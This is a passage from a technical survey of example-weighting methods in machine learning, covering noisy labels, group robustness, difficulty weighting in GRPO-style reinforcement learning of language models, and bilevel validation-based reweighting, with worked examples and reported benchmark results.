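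Substituting the best weights into the objective gives Σ min(ℓ_i, λ), apart from a constant. At a fixed λ, self-paced learning therefore minimises a capped loss, similar to the one that roughly describes FaceNet's semi-hard rule. *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (2018) proves that self-paced rules correspond to concave, increasing functions of the loss. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) proves that the alternating steps converge to critical points of the implied objective. That objective depends only on training losses, and it becomes the average training loss once λ is large enough.

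The table compares the weights of four rules, scaled to add up to 1.

| Rule | A | B | C | D (wrong label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average top-2 loss | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Tilted loss, t = −1 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Self-paced, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Starting with easy examples can separate C from D. One step of size 1 on the summed losses of A and B moves the parameters from (1, 0) to about (1.31, 0.45). C's loss falls to 1.25 and D's rises to 2.78, so raising λ to 1.5 adds C, which is correctly labeled, and still excludes D, which is mislabeled. This works because A and B also contain the second feature. If they contained only the first, C and D would still have equal losses.

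Small-loss selection applies the same idea to neural networks with noisy labels. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks at once, and each selects the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to learn from. It relies on the observation that networks learn clean, simple patterns in the first epochs and fit wrong labels later. The selecting network must already be fairly good, as *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) stresses, so Co-teaching keeps every example at first and discards more as training goes on.

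*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) found that the selected examples included fewer wrong labels when the model was closer to the true classifier, and that selecting by mean loss over several epochs worked better than selecting by current loss. All these methods assume that wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones, as *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024) states in a study of sewer inspections. A rare but correctly labelled example can be just as hard to learn as a wrongly labelled one.

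### When a high loss should raise the weight

Suppose a model classifies birds by their background alone. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an error by such a model comes from a minority group. The calculation can be extended to wrong labels. Let π be the share of minority images and η the share of labels that are wrong at random. The model's errors are then the correctly labelled minority images, which make up π(1 − η) of all images, and the mislabelled majority images, which make up (1 − π)η. Mislabelled minority images count as correct because the wrong label matches the background.

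The two kinds of error are equally common when π = η. Like C and D, they both make the model rely less on the background but have opposite effects on what it learns about the bird. About 5% of the Waterbirds training images belong to the two minority groups, so correctly labelled minority images would make up 84% of the errors if 1% of labels were wrong, 50% if 5% were wrong, and 11% if 30% were wrong.

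Experiments show the same pattern. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, group DRO's score fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA. *DORO* (2021) flipped 20% of the labels in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. This barely affected ordinary training but badly hurt two DRO methods. Removing outliers made both methods accurate and stable. In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled images to Waterbirds, and JTT selected them at least as often as the waterbirds on land.

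Discarding hard examples has the opposite risk, because it can remove examples from minority groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested a data-cleaning method that removes outliers. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with this method and 54.8% when they prevented it from removing minority images.

Wrong labels do harm here only if they produce high losses, so the overall noise rate is not enough to predict the harm. In Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a quarter of the labels are wrong, but a digit's colour usually agrees with its recorded label even when that label is wrong. A model that relies on colour therefore fits most of the wrong labels easily. Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 3.4% for ordinary training, 67.3% for JTT and 73.1% for group DRO. The group DRO figure is close to 75%, the highest accuracy the noise allows.

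*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of labels wrong. Raising the weights of high-loss examples still gave better results on out-of-distribution data than raising the weights of randomly chosen ones. The paper's explanation is that the losses of mislabelled examples vary erratically between epochs, so the method does not select them consistently.

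A high loss should therefore raise an example's weight if most high-loss labels are correct and hard cases will matter more in use than their share of the training data. It should lower the weight if most of those labels are wrong and the test data resemble the clean part of the training data. If the mix of groups will be the same in use as in training and only average accuracy counts, there is no reason to favour minority groups, even if the labels are clean. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, group DRO had lower average accuracy than ordinary training, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%.

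Weighting is hardest when the data contain both important minority groups and many wrong labels, because the loss alone is not enough to identify which examples to trust. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) covers both problems in one formulation, which reduces to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. Jo and colleagues instead use a small validation set with correct class and group labels. They give a training image more weight the more closely it matches minority-group validation images with the same class label. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike a real waterbird on land, so it gets little weight. With 30% of the training labels wrong, this method kept a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also sets weights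 from held-out data with group labels, and it gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero.

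## Difficulty weights in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used mainly for mathematics and programming, a language model writes answers to questions and a program checks them, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model learns from these attempts, and its success rate on a question measures how hard the question is. If the model never answers a question correctly, it has no right answer to learn from, whatever the question's weight.

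The usual objective is the mean of p over the training questions, where p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly. One of the most popular algorithms is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Mohri and colleagues used in their sampling experiments. In symbols, the advantage of answer i, among the G answers that the model writes to a question (typically 8 or 16), is

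A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the group's mean reward and standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then moves the parameters along

(1/G) Σ A_i ∇ ln π(y_i),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. Right answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Most implementations also limit how far a step can change these probabilities, which the derivations below leave out.

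### Two ways to write the weight

In a large group, r̄ is close to p and s is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the expected step is

E[(r − p) ∇ ln π(y)] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The two sides are equal because the mean of r ∇ ln π(y) is ∇p and the mean of ∇ ln π(y) is zero, since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. GRPO therefore multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9. In this form, the weight is largest for very easy and very hard questions.

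Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, use another form, which they credit to an earlier method called DisCO. Let u₊ be the mean of ∇ ln π(y) over right answers and u₋ the mean over wrong ones. A share p of the answers are right, each with an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a share 1 − p are wrong, each with an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying shares by advantages gives the expected step

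√(p(1 − p)) (u₊ − u₋).

This weight applies to the gap between right and wrong answers and is highest at p = 0.5. The two forms agree because ∇p = p(1 − p)(u₊ − u₋). The table compares GRPO with plain training, which subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by s.

| Success rate p | Plain, weight on ∇p | GRPO, weight on ∇p | Plain, weight on the gap | GRPO, weight on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
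| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If the gap is about the same size for every question, questions of medium difficulty change the model most under both methods, but GRPO's division by s reduces the difference. A question with p = 0.5 has 2.8 times the gap weight of one with p = 0.1 in plain training, and 1.7 times under GRPO.

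### The arcsine objective

The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so in the large-group limit GRPO maximises the sum of 2 arcsin(√p) over the training questions, where p is the success rate on each question, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Raising the success rate on one question from 0 to 10% increases this objective 3.2 times as much as raising it from 40% to 50%, and by the same amount as raising it from 90% to 100%.

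Any other weight that depends only on p also has the weight's integral as its objective. For example, rejection sampling trains only on the right answers and gives every question the same total weight. Its expected step is close to the gradient of ln p, so its weight on ∇p is about 1/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the final answer as a label and the reasoning before it as a hidden step, which makes −ln p the counterpart of cross-entropy. At p = 0.1, the weight on ∇p is 1 in plain training, 3.3 under GRPO and 10 with ln p as the objective.

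These weights are less extreme in groups of practical size. Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups gives GRPO with eight answers a weight on ∇p of 1.9 at p = 0.5, 2.3 at p = 0.1, and at most 2.65, however rare success is. GRPO with small groups is therefore much closer to plain training than the arcsine implies.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them increase with p, so a model that can answer every training question correctly maximises them all. The choice matters when doing better on one question means doing worse on another, or when training stops early. The result requires rewards of 0 or 1, and for graded rewards GRPO generally has no such objective.

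### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong give no signal. With eight independent answers, this happens 43% of the time at p = 0.1 and 92% of the time at p = 0.01. Zhou, Lu and colleagues point out in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) that answers to the same question tend to fail in similar ways, so the real chance of getting a right answer to a hard question is lower than this calculation implies.

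DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops these groups and draws more questions until mixed groups fill the batch, which is called dynamic sampling. The dropped groups contributed nothing to the gradient, so if every group counts equally, replacing them multiplies each question's expected contribution to the step by the same factor and leaves the questions' relative weights unchanged. More useful groups make each step less noisy, but the model has to write more answers.

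Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling also shifts the emphasis from right answers to wrong ones. They prove that with eight answers at p = 0.1, it multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by 1.92 and barely changes that of a right one. But these are averages per answer, and dynamic sampling also removes many wrong answers from the batch. The advantages in each group sum to zero with or without it, so right and wrong answers still carry equal total weight.

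Gan and colleagues' remedy may work for a different reason. They double the advantages of right answers whenever fewer than half the answers in a group are right. In the large-group limit, this multiplies the weight on ∇p by 2 − p, so hard questions get up to twice the weight. With two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5 points higher than with the best of the alternatives, which included GRPO and DAPO. They reported the best checkpoint of each run.

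### Normalisation as a step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain dividing by s as a way of choosing the step size. For a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of p as a function of the parameters is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)) near the current parameters. A standard rule makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature, and dividing by s does this for each question separately. On this account, training still aims to raise the mean of p, and normalisation only changes how fast it does so.

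The proof that GRPO converges faster than plain training assumes that the gradients of different questions are at right angles, so that training on one question does not affect another. Ge and colleagues found this nearly true at the start of training and less so later. When questions do interact, the unequal step sizes change the balance between them, and the expected step follows the arcsine objective instead of the mean of p.

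Importance sampling removes this bias. Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO, a variant that draws each question with a probability proportional to its reward standard deviation and then applies GRPO's normalised update. For example, two questions with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, so IS-GRPO draws them 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. Dividing these shares by the standard deviations gives 1.25 for both questions, so they have equal weight on ∇p and the objective is the mean of p again. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation but draws questions uniformly, so it is not importance sampling. The practical version of IS-GRPO uses running estimates of the standard deviations, so its correction is approximate.

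After 300 steps of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions was about 3 points higher with normalisation than without it on an easier set and 7 points higher on a harder one. The gap later narrowed. A 7-point difference is large, given that with eight answers the division changes the relative weights of mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, normalised and plain training ended within one standard deviation of each other in accuracy on those questions over three seeds, and IS-GRPO kept a small lead. Normalisation helped on held-out competition problems after training on a harder set, but Ge and colleagues ran only one seed.

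### Training only on easy, medium or hard questions

Selecting questions by difficulty is a cruder form of weighting, in which each weight is either 0 or 1. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped the training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, by how many of eight answers an untrained model got right. It then trained three models with GRPO on each subset. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

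| Training questions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy: all eight answers right | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium: at least one right | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard: none right | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Training on hard questions alone gave averages 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points lower than training on the full data. The two Qwen models ended within about a point of their starting accuracy, so they learned little from the hard questions, as expected when most groups have no right answer. The DeepSeek model did not improve on any subset, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty.

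The medium subset beats the full data by less than a point for every model, which is weak evidence. The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 0.67 points to the average across benchmarks. Both Qwen models got one more of these problems right with the medium subset, which accounts for all of the smaller model's gain and most of the larger one's. The paper also defines "medium" in two ways, and only one excludes questions with eight right answers, so the comparison may mostly show the effect of leaving out hard questions.

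The same study trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one question at a time. Of ten hard questions, three never produced a reward. Training on each of the other seven changed accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 64.0% to between 48.0% and 71.4%. In one damaging case, the model had guessed the answer to a geometry problem without reasoning. GRPO reinforced the guess, the average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. A lucky guess on a hard question has much the same effect as a wrong label, because GRPO gives a single right answer among eight an advantage of 2.65 whether it came from sound reasoning or from luck.

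### Giving hard questions more weight

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared GRPO's weighting with weightings that favour hard questions. Their simplest rule gives the gap a weight of 1 − p, which falls steadily as the model improves. The advantages are r_i/r̄ − 1, or −1 for every answer if the whole group is wrong. In that case, the model learns to avoid what it has just written, even without a right answer to imitate.

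This rule has almost the same objective as rejection sampling, because subtracting 1 from every advantage leaves the expected step unchanged. Heckel and colleagues still found rejection sampling less effective in practice, probably because its steps are noisier.

They tested the weights in four settings, with 8 or 16 answers per question:

| Model before training | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 2.5% correct | Arithmetic puzzles | About 80% with weights favouring hard questions, 74% with GRPO |
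| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.3% correct | GSM8K | Slightly better than GRPO |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO's mathematics questions | No clear difference |

In the arithmetic puzzles, all the methods reached about 74%. Many puzzles still had low success rates at that point, and only the methods favouring hard questions kept improving. Favouring hard questions gave little or no benefit in the other three settings. On GSM8K, groups in which every answer was wrong dominated the gradient at first, so training had to ignore them for the first 50 or 100 steps.

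Heckel and colleagues also derive the weight that raises the success rate p on a single question fastest, assuming p rises at a speed proportional to p(1 − p) w(p), where w is the weight on ∇p. With a fixed budget for the integral of w over p, GRPO's weight reaches the target in the fewest steps. If time is measured by the number of answers needed to find a right one, the best weight is 1/(p√(1 − p)), which strongly favours hard questions. The first result depends on the choice of budget. If the budget limits the weight on the gap instead, a constant gap weight is fastest, but in the arithmetic experiment that rule did no better than GRPO.

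Liao and colleagues recommend the opposite emphasis. They raise the weight of questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time, so that it consolidates what it has partly learned, and penalise changes on questions where every answer was right. They report better accuracy than DAPO on three mathematics benchmarks. They base their argument partly on a drop in the success rate on fully solved questions to about 95% after one training step, which they interpret as forgetting. But some drop would occur without any forgetting, because a model can get every answer in a group right by chance. If its true success rate on a question is 95%, all 16 answers will be right in 44% of groups, and a new group would still average 95%.

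### Raising the difficulty during training

The best difficulty may also change as the model learns. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using only questions whose current success rate lay in a chosen band. In one version the band stayed at 3–5 correct answers out of 8, and in another it moved in five stages from 5–7 correct answers to 1–3. The table gives test accuracy over three seeds.

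| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO on all questions | 64.4 |
| Medium band throughout (3–5 right) | 64.5 |
| Fixed order from easy to hard, set before training | 65.2 |
| Staged, after the moderately hard band (2–4 right) | 65.9 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates on the harder band (1–3 right) | 64.1 |

In all three runs, moving to moderately hard questions helped and moving to still harder ones hurt. For the first three methods, Li and colleagues reported the best test accuracy at any point in training, which favours those methods. They chose checkpoints for the staged runs without using the test set, so the staged runs' lead is more convincing than its size suggests. But most of that lead disappears when the staged runs are compared with the fixed order, even though difficulty estimates made before training soon go out of date. In a run of plain GRPO, only 21% of the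 questions that began in the medium band were still in it at the end.

### Success on training questions and on new ones

All these difficulty weights depend on p, the model's success rate on a training question. The arcsine, logarithm and mean of p are explicit objectives, but none of them measures success on new questions. If a question's reward comes from a lucky guess or a faulty answer key, a rise in p increases all three without making the model better at mathematics.

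Held-out data can still influence when the weights change. Li and colleagues set aside 128 questions for each difficulty band and moved to the next band when accuracy on the current band's set stopped improving. They did not use these sets to identify which training questions would improve held-out accuracy.

Some methods choose questions for their effect on held-out performance. *GradAlign* (2026) computes the average gradient on a trusted validation set and favors training questions whose gradients point in a similar direction. The paper argues that accuracy alone cannot determine which questions lead to useful updates. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) ranks training questions by their estimated influence on one or more validation sets. *LearnAlign* (2025) also compares gradients but uses no validation set. It selects the questions with the highest average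 scores against the rest of the training set, so its choice depends on what the training questions have in common.

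## Weights chosen by the gradient of a validation loss

Favouring training questions whose gradients resemble a validation gradient, as GradAlign does, is a shortcut for a problem that has an exact statement. Write V(θ) for the validation loss. The task is to find non-negative weights w that minimise

V(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) is the θ that minimises Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ).

Choosing example weights by their effect on a validation loss is bilevel optimisation, in which one minimisation is nested inside another. The inner problem is to train the model on the weighted training loss. The outer problem is to find the example weights that minimise the validation loss, which depends on them only through the trained model.

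The outer problem needs data separate from the training data. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) points out that weights chosen to minimise the weighted training loss could go to zero on all the data or on the easy part of it.

The bilevel problem minimises the validation loss, which estimates the loss on the target distribution as long as the validation examples come from that distribution. Ivanova and Ablin (2023) show in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* that the importance ratio solves this problem when the training and target distributions are known exactly, because weighting by the ratio turns the training loss into the loss on the target distribution. Other weights may lead to the same model, so a solution need not recover the ratio.

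### Looking one step ahead

Solving the problem exactly would mean training the model to convergence for every set of weights tried. Ren and colleagues consider only the next step. Suppose the model takes a step in which example i has weight ε_i:

θ(ε) = θ − α Σ ε_i ∇ℓ_i(θ), where α is the step size.

By the chain rule, the derivative of V(θ(ε)) with respect to ε_i, at ε = 0, is −α ∇V(θ)·∇ℓ_i(θ). A little weight on example i therefore lowers the validation loss if the training and validation gradients have a positive dot product. The rule sets negative dot products to zero, because training on a negative loss is usually unstable, and scales the rest to add up to 1:

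w_i = max(0, ∇V·∇ℓ_i) / Σ_j max(0, ∇V·∇ℓ_j).

The model then takes its real step with these weights, and the next batch starts again from zero.

For the four examples, we use one validation example whose label multiplied by its features is (0.5, 1.5). At the current parameters (1, 0), its p_t is 0.62 and the negative gradient of its loss is (0.19, 0.57).

| Example | Negative gradient | Dot product with the validation gradient | Weight |
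|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.15, 0.05) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | (0.16, 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| C | (−1.11, 1.60) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| D (wrong label) | (−1.11, −1.60) | −1.12 | 0 |

This rule distinguishes C from D because it uses the direction of the gradient as well as its size. A step of size 1 lowers the validation loss from 0.47 to 0.13 with these weights, but raises it to 0.50 with equal weights.

In a logistic model, the dot product of the two gradients equals (1 − p_i)(1 − p_v)(z_i·z_v), where z is label times features and v is the validation example. Since z_D·z_v is negative, D gets no weight at any setting of the parameters. Ren and colleagues derive a similar product for each layer of a deep network, multiplying the similarity of the two examples' inputs to the layer by the similarity of the gradients at its output. A training image gets a large weight if the network represents it much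 like a validation image and the two images' gradients point in similar directions.

Ren and colleagues also prove that the validation loss never rises from one step to the next if the steps are small enough and the whole validation set is used. The rule thus reduces V(θ) directly. It does not solve the bilevel problem, because it keeps no weights from batch to batch. It moves only in directions supplied by training gradients, and they argue that this restriction makes it less prone to overfitting than training on the validation images themselves.

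### The link to influence functions

The exact derivative of the bilevel objective is similar. At the inner minimum the weighted gradients cancel, so Σ w_j ∇ℓ_j(θ*) = 0. Raising w_i upsets this balance, and θ* has to move to restore it. Let H be the Hessian of the weighted training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. Differentiating the condition gives dθ*/dw_i = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i, and therefore

∂V/∂w_i = −∇V · H⁻¹∇ℓ_i.

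Statisticians call this kind of formula an influence function because it estimates how one training example affects the fitted model. Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017, and Ren and colleagues followed their analysis. The one-step rule leaves out H⁻¹ and uses the current parameters instead of those at the minimum.

The missing matrix, the inverse of the Hessian H, accounts for the rest of training. Later steps largely undo a change along a steep direction of the training loss but leave a change along a flat direction in place. Omitting the matrix hardly matters in the four-example model, where using the Hessian of the summed losses at (1, 0) would give weights of 0.05, 0.24, 0.70 and 0. For a large network, H is too big to invert.

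### Learning a curve from loss to weight

Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, keep what they learn about weights from one batch to the next. They train a small second network that takes an example's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Its single hidden layer of 100 units can approximate almost any continuous curve, including the rising weights of hard-example methods and the falling weights of self-paced learning. Each training step has three parts:

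1. The classifier takes a trial step with the current weights.
2. The weighting network changes its parameters to lower the validation loss after that trial step.
3. The classifier goes back and takes its real step with the new weights.

In the second part, each training example pushes the curve up at its own loss if its gradient agrees with the validation gradient, and down if the two disagree. Examples with equal losses share a point on the curve, so their pushes add up. The pushes from C and D sum to 0.70 − 1.12 = −0.42, which lowers both weights. With two copies of C for every D, the sum would be 0.28 and both weights would rise. A function of the loss can learn whether high-loss examples help on balance, but it cannot separate helpful from harmful examples that have the same loss.

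The learned curves match the choices people make by hand. On imbalanced data the weight rose with the loss, and when 40% of labels were wrong it fell as the loss rose. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with labels taken from sellers' text, the weight first rose and then fell as the loss increased, so moderately hard examples got the most weight.

Using more information than the loss alone can help. *CMW-Net* (2022) makes the weight depend on the class as well as the loss. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Holtz, Weng and Mishne, 2022) uses the gaps between the model's probability for the recorded class and its probability for each other class. Neither input would distinguish C from D if both had the same recorded label.

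### Results with small clean validation sets

Ren and colleagues first tested their rule on distinguishing handwritten fours from nines, using 5,000 images with up to 200 nines for every four. The validation set had ten images, balanced between the two digits and taken from the training data. At a ratio of 200, their rule's error rate rose by about 2%, while inverse-frequency weights, resampling and hard-example mining did far worse.

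Shu and colleagues compared both methods on the long-tailed CIFAR sets, with ten validation images per class. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.4 | 38.3 | 34.8 |
| Focal loss | 70.4 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| Effective-number class weights | 74.6 | 39.6 | 36.2 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the validation images | 71.3 | 41.8 | 38.2 |
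| One-step rule | 74.2 | 40.2 | 33.4 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 75.2 | 42.1 | 37.9 |

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, fine-tuning on the validation images did about as well as Meta-Weight-Net. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the rarest class has two training images and ten validation images, so the validation set provides more information about that class than the training set does. A method that uses only class counts can also match Meta-Weight-Net. Logit adjustment reached 43.9% accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-100, from a baseline almost identical to Meta-Weight-Net's.

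The case for learned weights is stronger when some training labels are wrong. Shu and colleagues used 1,000 correctly labeled validation images and changed 40% of the training labels, either to random classes or to one of two particular classes. They used a larger network in the experiments with random classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, two classes | CIFAR-100, two classes |
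|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.1 | 51.1 | 70.8 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the validation images | 80.5 | 52.5 | 74.1 | 46.4 |
| One-step rule | 86.9 | 60.8 | 85.7 | 51.0 |
| Loss correction (GLC) | 88.3 | 61.3 | 88.9 | 62.2 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 89.3 | 67.7 | 87.5 | 58.6 |

GLC uses the clean images to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as each other class, and corrects the loss accordingly. It performed best when the label errors had a regular pattern, as expected, since it can still learn from mislabelled images that a weighting method would discard. On Clothing1M, with 7,000 clean images, Meta-Weight-Net reached 73.7% accuracy, against 68.9% for cross-entropy and 73.5% for the next best method.

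As a control, Ren and colleagues tried random weights on the data with random label errors. They drew each weight from a normal distribution, set negative values to zero and scaled the rest to add up to 1. These weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.0% to 86.1%, and the one-step rule reached 86.9%, so about 95% of the rule's gain required no validation data. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which keeps the network from memorising wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, random weights reached 58.0% and the rule 61.3%, so choosing the weights mattered more there.

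The validation set mattered much more when all the wrong labels were a single "background" class. With 40% noise and ten clean images per class, random weights gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one-step rule gave 86.7%. But stopping an ordinary network's training early and then fine-tuning it on the clean images gave 85.2%. The rule's advantage over this fine-tuned network was larger on CIFAR-100, at 59.3% against 55.2%.

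The one-step rule needs very few clean images. In this setting, accuracy with 15 images in total was only about 2% lower than with larger sets, and it stopped improving beyond 100. Fine-tuning needed around 1,000 to match the rule. However, the rule reduces accuracy when the data have no defect to correct. On balanced CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Shu and colleagues measured 64.1% accuracy for the rule, 70.4% for Meta-Weight-Net and 70.5% for ordinary training.

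### Tuning gamma is the same problem with fewer variables

Tuning a weighting formula on validation data is also a bilevel problem. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tuning training settings this way, with an inner problem that trains a model with the proposed settings and an outer problem that scores it on held-out data. When Lin and colleagues chose γ and α for the focal loss by validation AP, their outer problem had two variables. Choosing how much more a lynx counts than a deer is an outer problem with one variable.

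The focal loss uses held-out performance only to choose γ and α, which leave little freedom in how examples are weighted. For instance, no value of γ can separate C from D, but one weight per example can. *AutoBalance* (2022) falls between these approaches, using the validation loss to set adjustments for each class. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, it learned larger adjustments for rarer classes.

The number of variables limits which search methods are practical. Trying ten values of γ takes ten training runs, and trying ten values each of γ and α takes a hundred. The same grid over 2,000 example weights would take 10^2000 runs. Random search also needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*. Gradients make the larger search possible because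 one backward calculation gives the direction in which to change each weight.

They also make it easier to overfit the validation set. If a search tries T settings fixed in advance and keeps the best on m validation examples, the expected difference between its validation error and its true error is at most

√(ln T / (2m)).

With 5,000 validation examples, the bound is 1.9 percentage points for 40 settings and only 2.9 points for 4,000. With 200 validation examples and 40 settings, it is 9.6 points. Bao and colleagues' bound for gradient-based tuning falls faster, in inverse proportion to the size of the validation set, but it rises as a power of the number of weight updates and can rise exponentially with the number of training steps between updates. These are upper limits, so they show where overfitting can happen but don't predict how large it will be.

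Experiments on handwritten digits agree with the bounds. Bao and colleagues gave half of 2,000 training images wrong labels and tuned one weight per image on 200 validation images. After many gradient updates, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. Random search did not overfit, but its validation loss stayed clearly higher and its test loss was relatively poor. With fewer variables to tune, the two methods fitted the validation data about equally well and random search had the lower test loss, so a plain search is hard to improve on for one or two variables.

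Penalizing large model parameters, or large values of the variables that set the example weights, reduced the overfitting in most of the tests. Using both penalties was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone.

### Why one step can mislead

A rule that sets weights by their effect on the validation loss after one step favors immediate progress. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found this bias in methods that tune the learning rate. A small learning rate reduces noise at once but slows later progress, so even with a 100-step horizon, the methods set the rate too small by several orders of magnitude. Partly for this reason, Ren and colleagues scale their weights to a fixed sum, which stops the rule from shrinking the step.

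The weights are still biased when their sum is fixed. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one parameter and two data sources, whose losses are θ²/2 and (θ − 1)²/2. The validation loss is θ²/2, so all the weight should go to the first source. If training starts at θ = −10, the gradients of the two sources are −10 and −11. A step on the second source therefore moves θ further towards 0, and the one-step rule favours it. This source would eventually pull θ past 0 to 1, but that matters only much later in training. Das and colleagues prove that if training starts far enough away, the weight of the first source goes to 0 instead of 1.

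Their remedy is to update the source weights less often and account for more training steps in each update. If training takes N steps and the loss of each source is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), the best number of steps between weight updates, called the horizon here, grows like ln N with exact gradients and like √(N ln N) with noisy ones. They tested this on handwritten digits from three sources: ordinary images, rotated images and images with wrong labels. They used rotated images for validation. With short horizons, the rotated source got too little weight and the validation loss was high. Moderate horizons worked best, and very long ones left too few weight updates. The experiment is small and no large network has a strongly convex loss, so the exact rates are a rough guide at most.

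Longer horizons use more memory, because the intermediate steps must be stored and memory use grows in proportion to their number, although newer methods such as metagradients reduce it. Longer horizons can also make the weights fit the validation set more closely. In *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022), test loss rose when 2,000 example weights were tuned on 1,000 validation images with eight training steps per weight update. The short horizon that biases the one-step rule may therefore also limit overfitting.

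Ren and colleagues estimate that looking even one training step ahead makes training take about three times as long as usual, because it requires a trial step, a validation pass and gradients with respect to the example weights.

### Collapse onto a few examples

Most practical methods update the example weights and the model together. Ivanova and Ablin studied what happens when the weights change much faster than the model. The gradients then stay almost fixed while the weights change, so the same few examples keep gaining weight. If all examples have the same Hessian, all the weight ends up on the example whose gradient agrees best with the validation gradient. In general, if the weights converge, the number of examples with nonzero weight is at most the number of model parameters. This limit rules nothing out for a network with more parameters than training examples, but the weights still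 tend to collapse onto a few examples.

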